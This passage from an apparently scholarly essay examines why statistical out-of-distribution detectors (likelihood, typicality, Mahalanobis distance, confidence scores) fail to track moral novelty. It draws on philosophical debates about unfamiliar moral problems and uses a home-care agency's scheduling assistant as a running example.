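The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$. The second, the entropy of $Q$, measures how varied its inputs are. Foreign inputs can therefore have a high average likelihood because they vary little.

Suppose ordinary values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model has learned this distribution exactly. Ordinary values then have an average log-likelihood of −1.42, while foreign values clustered tightly around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, have an average of −0.92. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image behaved this way independently, the log-likelihood of foreign images would be about 1,500 units higher on average, and almost every foreign image would score as more ordinary than almost every ordinary one. Likelihood ratios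 avoid this effect on average, because the entropy of the incoming data appears in both likelihoods and cancels.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that, in spaces with many dimensions, the region of highest density can contain almost no samples. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it ($\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$) because the region near the centre is so small. This may also explain why the CIFAR-10 model never generates images resembling house numbers, even though it assigns them high likelihood.

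Their repair is to flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. An input counts as typical if

$$\bigl|-\log p(x) - H(P)\bigr| \le \epsilon,$$

where $H(P)$ is the model's entropy, which the researchers estimate from the average over its training data, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted deviation. In practice they average the log-likelihoods of a batch of inputs, because a single one varies too much. With false alarms at about 1%, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each contained 150 images. When Glow had learned from photographs of faces, CIFAR-10 images had almost the same range of likelihoods as the faces, so no threshold could separate them. The need for batches is also a problem for the home-care agency's assistant, which has to decide about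 one message at a time.

Typicality also depends on what the designer measures. A point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 is at a typical distance from the centre, 55.4. But its coordinates average 1, while the average for samples from the distribution is almost always within 0.06 of zero, so by that measure the point is extremely atypical. The reverse is true of the centre, which has a typical average but an atypical distance.

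Density has a similar weakness. In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020), Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinates can change which points have low density, even though the data stay the same. For example, replacing every value from a normal distribution with its percentile makes the density equal everywhere, so even an exact density model can't be used to identify outliers.

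### Whether a better model would help

Some researchers attribute the failures to the models instead. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that models of images are probably misspecified, meaning that they cannot represent the true distribution. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters gives its highest likelihood to the empty space between them. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the explanation. If photographs and house numbers don't overlap, a perfect model of photographs would give house numbers a likelihood of zero, but actual models don't. But *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a generalised typicality test worked well with such models, and concluded that the earlier failures were not clear evidence of a bad fit. *A Geometric Explanation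 of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) suggests that a model can give simple images a high density but very little total probability, because they occupy a region with few dimensions. Combining likelihood with an estimate of that local dimension worked much better than likelihood alone.

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, showed that the two famous collections are easy to tell apart. A tiny neural network with three hidden units, trained on examples of both, classified 99.1% of house numbers and 95.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Even an ordinary multivariate normal distribution fitted only to the photographs reached an AUROC of 1.0, so the reversal is not inevitable for this pair. But when Just and Ghosal used pictures of clothes as the ordinary data and handwritten digits as the OOD data, models with a higher likelihood on ordinary images did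 not reliably detect the digits better:

| Model | Parameters | Average log-likelihood of clothes | AUROC for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.3 million | 294 | 0.865 |
| Masked autoregressive flow, 5 layers | 1.1 million | 613 | 0.918 |
| Masked autoregressive flow, 10 layers | 34.6 million | 1,749 | 0.735 |
| Block neural autoregressive flow | 44.4 million | 1,906 | 0.500 |

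The last model fitted the reference data, the clothes, best but detected the digits no better than chance. A designer who chose a model by its fit would therefore have chosen the worst of the four detectors.

### What distance and confidence measure

Most practical detectors score an input using a classifier's features or confidence instead of a generative model. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these scores have a more basic fault because they don't measure how likely it is that the input came from a different distribution. A distance score measures how far the input's features are from those of past inputs, and a confidence score measures how clearly one of the known labels fits. When either quantity diverges from that likelihood, no adjustment to the formula will make the score correct.

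Their simplest example is a classifier that learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. The researchers then gave it pictures of dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because the task hadn't required the network to tell them apart. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Similarly, an assistant that has learned only to sort messages into bookings, changes and cancellations might represent a request to witness a will much like a booking, because both ask for a carer at a certain time.

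Li and colleagues tested how much of this problem a better distance formula could fix. They used four classifiers trained on the thousand categories of the ImageNet photo collection. For each, they trained a linear "oracle" on the features of both ordinary and OOD images, though a real detector would not have the OOD images to learn from. Even the oracle confused some ordinary and OOD images, and the researchers conclude that no method using the same features could avoid these errors. That may be slightly too strong, because a nonlinear oracle might do better.

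Detectors also make errors because most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty. When the researchers used OOD examples to select the most useful dimensions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the dimensions that worked best for one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so a designer can't know which dimensions to keep without knowing what kind of unusual input will arrive.

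A classifier's confidence can be low on familiar inputs and high on novel ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which label to choose. Confidence scores separated these photographs from truly OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In another case, a classifier of cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks.

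Li and colleagues tested 14 image models on three OOD collections to measure how common such mistakes are. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images and measured the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepted (FPR@95). That share averaged 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and over 60% for three other confidence scores.

The results for text were worse. BART, a language model, had learned from sentence pairs in many genres to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Tests using its confidence scores accepted 95% to 96% of pairs based on image captions, about the same share as for ordinary pairs. For pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the paper's text reports acceptance rates above 92%, but its table gives 83% to 88%. Confidence was nearly useless for detecting that text came from a different source. Some of the confidence may still have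 been justified, because the caption pairs set the same task and BART may have answered many of them correctly.

These results can be reconciled with the near-perfect separation of newsgroup posts from other texts in the previous section, because the two involve different models. Uppaal and colleagues measured distance in the embeddings of a general language model, before any training on the newsgroup task. Li and colleagues' main argument is about models trained only to distinguish the ordinary classes. But the general embeddings also missed most headlines on unfamiliar topics when these came from the same source as the familiar ones, which fits the argument about irrelevant features.

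### Scale, ensembles and examples of outliers

Larger models with broader training are better at detecting OOD images. On the hardest of the three image collections, a small network accepted 84.6% of OOD images by one confidence score, while the largest model accepted 44.8%. Training on more varied images teaches a model features that a narrow task would not require. But the improvement was slow, and the oracle's error remained above 5% even with the largest model. The best actual detector also performed well below the oracle, so scale did not eliminate the problem of irrelevant features.

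Ensembles combine the answers of several separately trained models, on the theory that the models will disagree about unfamiliar inputs. On the bacterial DNA, Ren and colleagues found that an ensemble of 20 classifiers raised the AUROC from 0.634 to 0.695. Li and colleagues object that disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, not the origin of the input. With enough ordinary data, the models would all agree, even on OOD inputs. They tested this with a related method that estimates uncertainty about a classifier's parameters. As they added ordinary training data, that uncertainty shrank and detection became worse.

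Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about a collection of unusual examples. It improved the detection of new classes in most of Li and colleagues' tests, but not for handwritten digits, which probably differed too much from the training examples. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in unfamiliar styles. With this training, the home-care agency's assistant could flag more odd messages but become worse at handling the request to rearrange a visit written as an Elizabethan couplet.

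A designer can instead add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as something else because they resemble cups, but it failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Combining distance with confidence was no more dependable. The combination improved detection on images of textures for some models, but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections.

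### The missing half of the comparison

Bayes' rule shows what an ideal detector would need. The odds that an input is OOD are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ordinary}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ordinary})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ordinary})}.$$

A density model estimates only the denominator of the first fraction on the right. Whether a low density should cause alarm also depends on the numerator, which is how likely the input would be if it came from elsewhere.

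Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single number $x$. Ordinary values follow $N(0,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD values follow $N(2,1)$. An exact model of the ordinary data gives lower density to values further from 0, so it ranks inputs by $|x|$. Let $X$ be a random ordinary value and $Y$ a random OOD value. The AUROC is the chance that $|Y| > |X|$, which happens when $Y-X$ and $Y+X$ have the same sign. These are independent, and each follows $N(2,2)$, so each is positive with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.921$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Therefore

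$$\text{AUROC} = 0.921^2 + 0.079^2 \approx 0.86.$$

A badly wrong model that places the ordinary data around −10 gives lower density to larger values of $x$ throughout the relevant range, so it ranks inputs almost exactly by $x$. Its AUROC is the chance that $Y > X$, which is about 0.92. The wrong model detects OOD inputs better because the exact model gives −2 and 2 the same density, although OOD values are much more likely to be near 2.

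However, the wrong model does better only because its error happens to suit where the OOD values lie in this example. If they came from $N(-2,1)$ instead, its AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the exact model's would stay at 0.86. A designer who doesn't know where unusual inputs will come from has good reason to prefer the exact model. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes a general version of this defence. If OOD inputs are spread evenly over the space, the numerator in Bayes' rule is constant, and ranking by density is optimal. The paper proves that this holds in some representations. Finding one still requires some assumption about what OOD inputs are like, so the defence limits Li and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't remove the difficulty they identified.

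The designer also has to decide which differences matter. Li and colleagues imagine ordinary data that contain 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed could treat a typical dog as 100 times more unusual than a typical cat, which wouldn't help someone looking for other animals. A coarser description, with only "dog" and "cat", would suit that purpose. They conclude that the right description depends on what the user means by OOD, and may be hard to specify even then.

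*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes its findings as complementary to those of Li and colleagues. It cites their strange finding that making a distance score's description of the ordinary data less accurate can improve detection, and treats this as independent support for its analysis. But it deals with a different problem, that an apparent failure can come from a faulty test. One benchmark had placed a class that the model had trained on among the OOD examples. Unlike the irreducible errors, this failure disappeared when the researchers corrected the data, and the AUROC rose from 0.326 to 0.911.

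### What counts as ordinary for a language model

The benchmark's mistake was easy to correct because the researchers knew which classes the model had trained on. Outsiders often can't check what a large language model trained on. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that the size, composition and origin of the training text are difficult to audit. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) says that text collected from across the web is so varied that it has blurred the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

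It is hard to tell from likelihood whether a model trained on a particular text. The usual test is whether the model gives the text an unusually high likelihood, but a model may also predict a new text well because people repeat phrases and write in similar patterns. The paper on pretraining data reports that texts inside and outside the training data can have overlapping likelihoods, and therefore adjusts for how uncertain the model's predictions are.

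Researchers who need inputs that are certainly OOD may have to train their own model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with a small language model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain almost no spelling mistakes, so misspelling a chosen share of the words produces a kind of text the model has almost certainly never seen. The paper also treats unusual styles and jailbreak prompts, which are attempts to make a model break its rules, as OOD. Outsiders can't be as sure that these inputs are new to a commercial model, because its training data may include both.

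Uncertainty about the training data also makes good test results harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues compared 54 image models, detection improved sharply for those whose earlier training had included the larger collection from which the OOD images came. Those models had already learned about that kind of image, so their scores may exaggerate how well they would detect something new. The same could happen when a language model does well on a published collection of unusual texts.

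One way around the problem is to define "ordinary" by the task, as Uppaal and colleagues do. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) recommends fine-tuning a model on chosen in-distribution data, so that its broad knowledge helps separate that data from everything else. If the agency used its own archive as the reference data, it would know exactly what its detector compares new messages with.

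But a quick answer was originally suspect because the model had learned from few similar examples, and most of a language model's examples come from its pretraining data, not from the agency's archive. The model may therefore handle a couplet easily even if it is new to the archive. A message about a medicine that reached the market after the model's training ended could be worded like hundreds the agency has already received. The detector would probably accept it, although the model's training data contained nothing about the medicine.

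## What makes a situation morally new

Even the best novelty detector can show only that an input is unlike past ones. To judge whether it would make a good trigger for moral deliberation, we also need to know what makes a moral question new. Philosophers disagree about this, and much of their debate responds to a proposal by Joshua Greene.

### Greene's principle

In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are fast, mostly emotional responses, and the manual mode is conscious reasoning. Greene argues that automatic responses work well only when trial and error has shaped them, and he knows of three ways this can happen. Genes may give people a fear of snakes, culture can make them fear guns even if no gun has ever harmed them, and personal experience teaches them not to touch a hot stove.

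Joshua Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if it is one "with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". He says it would be a "cognitive miracle" if people had reliably good instincts about such problems. His No Cognitive Miracles Principle is therefore that people should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on controlled reasoning when they face unfamiliar moral problems.

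To apply the principle, people have to know which problems are unfamiliar. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, sets out Greene's two signs. A problem is probably unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do without seeming to disagree about the facts. Greene's examples include climate change, global poverty and the trolley dilemmas of moral philosophy. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a bridge into its path.

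Greene believes that emotion leads people to judge that pushing the man is wrong, while reasoning leads them to judge that saving more lives is better. He concludes that people should lean towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes ultimately matter, when they face unfamiliar problems.

Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, dispute the evidence for this step. In the usual dilemmas, saving more lives always requires action, so someone who would act no matter how many people it saved seems to be weighing outcomes. Their preferred method adds dilemmas in which acting does more harm than good, or in which a moral rule requires action. This lets researchers separate concern for consequences from concern for rules and from a general readiness to act. The case for a trigger doesn't depend on this dispute, because it requires only that fast responses be unreliable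 on unfamiliar problems.

### Sorting problems by familiarity

Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, argues that nobody can sort moral problems into familiar and unfamiliar ones, and that Greene should abandon the distinction. He first argues that if any relevant experience made a problem familiar, no problem would be unfamiliar. Greene's own example of an unfamiliar problem is driving a car for the first time, but a learner can already judge distances and read signs. Requiring more experience is a standard that is hard to apply consistently. Guns and cars are both recent inventions, and if culture can teach people to fear guns, it can also teach future drivers to watch for pedestrians.

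Perhaps a problem is unfamiliar when its parts are familiar but their combination is new. This fits the trolley dilemmas, since people know what it means to kill or save someone but have never faced this choice. Dale objects that almost every decision combines familiar things in a new way. Even with an age-old disease, people have to consider the patient's history, the cost and the current state of medicine.

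Dale also doubts that brain scans could supply a threshold. Of the six brain regions in Greene's emotional system, he finds only one linked solely to emotion, and Greene's reasoning system includes that region too. People also differ in how familiar they are with the same problem. The daughter of climate scientists may have thought about climate change since childhood, while her friend has hardly considered it. Each could try to judge their own familiarity, but people are not very good at understanding their own mental states.

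These objections weaken Greene's argument more than they weaken the idea of a trigger, because Greene's argument requires whole classes of problems to be unfamiliar to people in general. The home-care agency needs a threshold for only one assistant, and can choose it by weighing misses against false alarms. But Dale's point about combinations still applies. Every message differs from every earlier one in some way, so the designer has to decide which differences matter.

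Familiarity also depends on how the fast process works, as Stephen Butterfill argues in his lecture notes *Cognitive Miracles*. Expert chess players rely on fast processes, even though humans evolved without chess. Someone who has never seen a cartoon can still follow the moving objects in one, because the fast processes for physical events use simple principles that also apply to drawings. Conversely, Butterfill suggests in *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* that some ordinary-looking situations may be unfamiliar even to experts, since fast processes have characteristic errors that expertise doesn't remove. Researchers know little about the fast processes behind moral judgement, so they can't tell which cases are unfamiliar just by looking at them. Engineers have the same problem with a neural network they don't fully understand.

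Butterfill describes two ways to apply the principle without this knowledge. One is to treat disagreement as a warning sign, as Greene does. The other comes from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who advises people to trust an intuition when their past experience is representative of the present situation and came with plenty of valid feedback. A scheduling assistant may often lack such feedback. If it wrongly cancels an insulin visit, the harm appears in a hospital's records and may never appear in the assistant's own. The assistant might then have learned nothing from thousands of past cancellations about which ones were dangerous.

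### Training that fits the problem

Greene's side can answer Dale better with the account of intuition in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) than with a list of unfamiliar problems. In that account, a good intuition requires good data (a sufficiently representative set of cases) and good training (feedback that matches the values of the people who will rely on it). Whether the data are representative depends on the problem. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean, but not for ice fishing in Manitoba.

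On this account, familiarity is a relation between a learner and a problem, so the same problem can be familiar to one person and new to another. The account also suggests which changes in a situation matter. A rat that has learned a route to cheese purely by habit can't easily adjust if the cheese moves, because the same turns no longer lead to it. A driver meets a new combination of traffic every morning, but braking still stops the car. Greene argues that the footbridge dilemma is more like the moved cheese. Violence against an innocent person reliably has bad consequences in ordinary life, but the dilemma stipulates that here it has the best consequences.

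Bad training is harder to notice than bad data. Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it can't taste. Every meal is familiar and seems to go well, so a novelty detector wouldn't flag anything. He thinks something similar happens in disputes between groups. People learn which views their group rewards, and more experience may strengthen the bias.

Slow reasoning doesn't automatically correct these faults, because some of its inputs are fast responses. Greene warns that without an explicit understanding of how those responses go wrong, long deliberation may just produce a compromise between good and bad intuitions.

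### Origins and reasons

In his treatment of the footbridge case, Greene assumes that the feeling against pushing the man is a rough guide to consequences. Other philosophers think it reflects a separate moral reason. According to the doctrine of double effect, an intended harm is harder to justify than an equal harm that is only foreseen. Greene replies that this doctrine merely summarises people's intuitions.

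Lott objects that philosophers have given reasons for the doctrine of double effect. Warren Quinn, for example, argued that someone who intends a harm treats the victim as material for their own plans, which is especially inappropriate among free and equal people. Lott says that if this or another reason is good, the doctrine is justified wherever the intuition behind it came from, and that otherwise people should doubt it even without psychological evidence.

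Greene makes the same argument about Joe and Jane, siblings who grew up apart, fell in love as adults and take precautions against having children. He says that disgust at incest evolved to prevent genetic disease, so people shouldn't condemn the couple unless they have another reason to. For Lott, this argument depends on the search for other reasons. The evolutionary explanation may prompt that search, but it can't settle the result.

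Lott's critique affects what a trigger should look for, but it doesn't count against having one, because a trigger only has to prompt a search. Even a long history of experience doesn't show that a judgement is justified, which is a reason to define moral novelty by gaps in the available guidance rather than by a lack of experience. On this definition, a case is morally new if it has morally relevant features, or a combination of them, that accepted rules and settled cases do not resolve.

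Disagreement is a more useful sign of moral novelty under this definition, because informed disagreement about what to do is good evidence that no accepted answer exists. Dale rejects disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity because people also disagree about familiar problems. "Accepted" has to mean accepted by a particular group, such as a profession or the courts. An accepted answer can also be wrong.

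### Five ways in which guidance can run out

A case can include a new morally relevant feature, such as the software agent's consent on Mrs K.'s behalf.

Sometimes each feature of a situation is familiar but the combination is new. Suppose a care agency's rules let clients refuse any visit but forbid the agency to suddenly withdraw help from anyone who depends on it. A client now refuses her visits, but her frail brother, who has never been a client, relies on the meals that the carer cooks for them both. The two rules conflict, and the agency has no rule that ranks them in a case like this.

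A feature that normally favors an action may also count against it in a new context. A client's wish for fewer visits is normally a reason to send fewer. If months of isolation have made her withdraw from people, the same wish may be a reason to offer more company. Staff could reasonably disagree about whether to treat it that way, and the agency may never have decided.

The fourth possibility is that a rule applies but no longer serves its purpose. The standard example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed in 1958. Hart thought the rule plainly covers cars, but that it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Lon Fuller replied that even the plain cases depend on what the rule is for. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial.

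An ambulance coming for a collapsed visitor makes the conflict sharper. It is certainly a vehicle, so the rule's wording clearly covers it. If the rule exists to keep visitors safe, keeping the ambulance out would defeat its purpose. If it exists to keep the park quiet, the siren is exactly what it was meant to prevent, and the argument for admitting the ambulance has to come from the value of the visitor's life. People therefore have to know a rule's purpose before they can tell whether a case falls outside it. Lott's point about Joe and Jane also applies, since a rule that no longer serves its original purpose may have acquired another.

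Finally, there may be no rule that applies. A widower asks the agency's assistant to keep confirming his late wife's Thursday visits because he finds the messages comforting. The agency has rules about accurate records and real appointments, but none about a pretence that both sides understand, so somebody has to work out the answer, even though little may depend on it.

### Precedent and relevant differences

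Courts also face Dale's problem that every case is different. In legal systems that follow precedent, a court must usually apply the rule from a higher court's earlier decision unless it can distinguish the new case by pointing to a relevant difference.

Two English cases about promises between spouses show how this works. In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a husband's promise to pay his wife £30 a month, because couples on good terms don't normally intend such arrangements to be legally binding. In *Merritt v Merritt* (1970), the same court enforced a husband's written promise to transfer the family home to his wife. He had already left her, and the court held that separated couples normally intend their agreements to be binding.

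The philosopher Joseph Raz described the limits on this practice. A court that distinguishes a case may only narrow the earlier rule, and the narrower rule must still support the earlier result. Let $A$ mean that one spouse has made a promise to the other, $C$ that they are on good terms, and $X$ that the promise is not legally binding. The rule

$$A \Rightarrow X$$

then becomes

$$A \land C \Rightarrow X.$$

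This still explains the result in *Balfour*, where $C$ was true, but leaves the court free to decide *Merritt* differently.

The two cases also differed in their dates and the spouses' names, but a court could not have relied on those differences because they were irrelevant to the reason for the earlier decision. The same test answers much of Dale's objection. A new combination of facts makes a case morally new only if some difference could bear on the reasons behind the settled cases and no accepted decision establishes whether it does. Computer scientists have written software that compares cases with precedents, and have also formalized the comparison.

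Applying the test to Mrs K.'s software agent means asking why the agency accepts consent from certain relatives. A program with access to all her letters might qualify if the reason is that relatives know her wishes, but it does not qualify if the reason is that they can answer for a bad decision. The agency never needed to choose between these reasons while only people gave consent.

### The particularist objection

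If moral particularists, most prominently Jonathan Dancy, are right, the trigger cannot rely only on a fixed list of morally relevant features, such as consent, dependence and irreversible harm. They think a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. Pleasure is usually a reason to do something, for example, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. Other facts matter only through their effect on reasons. A promise normally gives someone a reason to act, but it may give none if they made it under threat.

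If this is right, a list that records consent as present can miss the fact that makes the consent worthless. Adding "free from threats" would help with that case, but particularists expect endless further exceptions. Their opponents reply that a careful description removes the reversals. They might say that pleasure counts in favour of an action only when it is innocent, and that innocent pleasure never counts against one. This preserves the principle, but the designer then needs a trigger that can recognise innocence.

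Extreme particularism would make a trigger useless, because if settled cases gave no guidance about the next one, every case would need slow reasoning. But Dancy himself allows that some features have a default effect unless something in the situation changes it. A trigger could list these defaults and the facts known to change them. The list would still miss exceptions nobody had thought of, so the particularist objection makes it less useful but not worthless.

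### Rarity, stakes and difficulty

The ambulance also shows how moral novelty differs from rarity and from high stakes. Once the council has added an exception for emergency vehicles, the next ambulance in the park is no longer a morally new case, though it may be just as rare and the visitor's life just as important. A case can also become common while the moral question it raises remains open. For example, the agency could receive consent from software agents every day for a year without ever deciding whether to accept it.

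Difficulty is also distinct from moral novelty. A snowstorm might leave the agency with twelve carers for forty urgent visits. Planning the routes would take a lot of computation, even if everyone agreed that clients who need medicine come first. It can also be hard to find out whether a confused client understands what she is refusing, even when the law is clear about what understanding requires. Both cases may deserve slow reasoning, but the first needs better planning and the second better evidence. Greene makes a similar distinction when he counts disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity only if the parties have adequate access to the facts.

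The definition awkwardly counts even an old dispute as morally new if no accepted guidance resolves it. Abortion could qualify, although people have argued about it for centuries and, as Dale points out, almost everyone has given such issues some thought. "Morally unsettled" would describe an old dispute more naturally, but a system that had to act on one would have the same reason to deliberate as it would on a new question.

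### When the norms already exist

A case can also seem new only because nobody has looked for existing guidance. Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, argues that writers on AI ethics often treat AI as a separate moral domain that needs new principles, and so overlook the norms of the practices in which people use it. He builds on Helen Nissenbaum's view that each social setting has its own norms about who may share which information.

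One of Mussgnug's examples is mental health chatbots. Some companies share what users tell these chatbots for use in targeted marketing. Therapists have long had norms of confidentiality, and the companies offer a comparable service, even if a lawyer might find it an open question what chatbot users are owed. Another example is estimating poverty from satellite and mobile phone data. Developers often fail to validate the poverty measures on which they train their models, although validation is already good practice among researchers who measure poverty. Mussgnug also cites Donald Gotterbarn's joke that if using a computer were enough to make something a matter of computer ethics, robbing someone with a scalpel would be a matter of medical ethics.

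Mussgnug says that existing norms often contain the lessons of past failures, so people who depart from them should have to justify it. He doesn't claim that the norms are always right. His examples support his argument well, but they don't show how often AI raises questions that existing norms can't answer. He also sets aside the possibility of autonomous general intelligence, which he allows might require a more fundamental rethinking.

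A mistaken claim of novelty may do more harm than an ordinary false alarm, which mostly wastes time. A slow process that wrongly concluded that no rule applied might invent one and set aside protections that people already had. It should therefore first search for existing norms that cover the case. For the message about Mrs K.'s consent, it could find that most care agencies would check doubtful consent with the client herself, so the assistant could arrange a phone call to her. That would settle what to do about Thursday's ironing, but not whether a program can consent for her when she can't be reached.

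### Habit, surprise and moral change

Accepted guidance also changes, sometimes because an experience makes people question what they had taken for granted. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, distinguishes this kind of surprise, which makes people reconsider their understanding of themselves, the world or their place in it, from a mere failure to predict an event.

Research on machine learning contains a related distinction, which Delacroix takes from work by Mohammadjavad Faraji. Shannon surprise measures how unexpected an observation $x$ is under a model, and equals $-\log p(x)$, the likelihood score that some novelty detectors use. Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changes beliefs about the model itself. A common formula for it is

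$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\theta\mid x)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr),$$

where $p(\theta)$ describes the beliefs before the observation and $p(\theta\mid x)$ describes them afterwards.

Shannon surprise and Bayesian surprise can differ sharply. Any roll of a die known to be fair has a Shannon surprise of $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58 bits, but a Bayesian surprise of zero, because it reveals nothing new about the die. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If it lands heads, the Shannon surprise is only 0.42 bits, but the chance that it has two heads rises from a half to two thirds, which gives a Bayesian surprise of 0.08 bits. Similarly, an agency may learn nothing new about its duties from an unlikely message but change its understanding of them after a fairly ordinary one.

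Delacroix doubts that either measure captures the surprises that matter in ethics. She connects these surprises with habit. Habits can prevent surprise because people stop noticing what they do, but surprise also depends on habit, since someone without settled expectations would have nothing to revise. Breaking a deep habit can be painful or disorienting for people, and she thinks computers are unlikely to experience anything comparable. She therefore expects moral change to work differently in machines than in people, and perhaps to lead machines to values that people can't understand.

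This prediction relies on a disputed theory about the role of bodily feelings in habit, and Delacroix says it would be speculation to decide now whether computers could ever have such feelings. A trigger may not need them, since it only has to identify a judgement that deserves another look. Her claim that ethics remains a work in progress is more secure. She argues that a system that infers values from people's behaviour will tend to reinforce the status quo, partly because it is likely to miss the significance of isolated acts of moral courage.

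A case can therefore become morally new without any change in the input. Suppose the agency has always let a mildly confused client's son decide about her visits. One day she lucidly tells a carer that nobody ever asks her, and the staff begin to question the practice. The son's next message may read exactly like his earlier ones, but the agency no longer has an agreed answer to it.

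## Why statistical and moral novelty come apart

A novelty detector would score the son's next message the same way it scored his earlier ones, because only the staff's view of the practice has changed.

Some notation helps to explain why. Let $x$ be the input, such as the text of a message, and let $m(x)$ be its morally relevant description, a list of the facts that count for or against each possible action. When Mrs K.'s software agent cancels her ironing visit, $m(x)$ includes the facts that a program claims to consent for her and that she loses little if nobody comes. The detector scores $x$. Moral novelty depends on $m(x)$ and on what people have settled. Texts that look nothing alike can have the same moral description, and texts that differ by one word can have different ones, so all four combinations occur:

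| | Morally settled | Morally unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual input** | "Could Tuesday's visit be an hour later?" | "Mrs K. consents to the cancellation of Thursday's visit", from her software agent |
| **Unusual input** | The request in Elizabethan verse to move a visit | The widower's request to keep confirming his late wife's visits |

A detector that responds only to $x$ would raise a false alarm on the verse and miss the software agent. It would probably flag the widower's request, but only because few people write such messages. If he had written "Please confirm Thursday's visit for my wife as usual", it would probably have raised no alarm. The table leaves out stakes, so the cancellation of Mrs K.'s insulin visit belongs in the same cell as the request to come an hour later, though far more depends on the cancellation.

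### A small change among many

An embedding can register a moral change that is still too small to affect the overall score. Suppose an embedding has 768 numbers, as MPNet's does, and that across ordinary messages these numbers are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of their squares,

$$D^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{768} x_i^2.$$

It averages 768 for ordinary messages, with a standard deviation of about 39. A threshold of about 834 flags 5% of these messages.

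Now suppose one of the numbers reflects whether a person or a program gave consent, and the software agent's message shifts it by three standard deviations. This adds only 9 to the average squared distance, so the alarm rate rises from 5% to about 8%. A one-sided test on that number alone, with the same 5% rate of false alarms, would catch about 91% of such messages. A change of style that moves 100 of the numbers by one standard deviation each adds 100 to the average squared distance, and the detector flags it about 78% of the time.

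The more features there are, the more often the detector misses the same moral change. It would catch the change about half the time with ten features and about 16% of the time with 100. With all 768, the moral feature would have to shift by about eight standard deviations before the detector caught half the cases. This holds even if no single feature represents consent, because under these assumptions a shift of the same length in any direction has the same effect on the detector.

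The assumption that features are independent matters more. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9, and only one of them shifts by three standard deviations. Because the features usually vary together, this shift adds $9/(1-0.9^2) \approx 47$ to the average squared distance and raises the alarm rate to about 33%. A distance score can therefore respond to an unusual combination of features if the embedding records both and they normally occur together. The features of real embeddings are neither independent nor Gaussian, so these percentages are only illustrative.

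Negation can reverse a sentence's meaning with a small change in wording. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. In one model, the paraphrase had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the original, and the negation had 0.94. These correspond to distances of 0.60 and 0.35, so a nearest-neighbour novelty score would be higher for the paraphrase than for the negation.

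Cao found the same pattern more widely. When people had judged two sentences very dissimilar, the models placed the first sentence closer to its own negation than to the second in 99.27% of cases on average. Even when people had judged the two sentences nearly equivalent, the negation was closer about 23% of the time.

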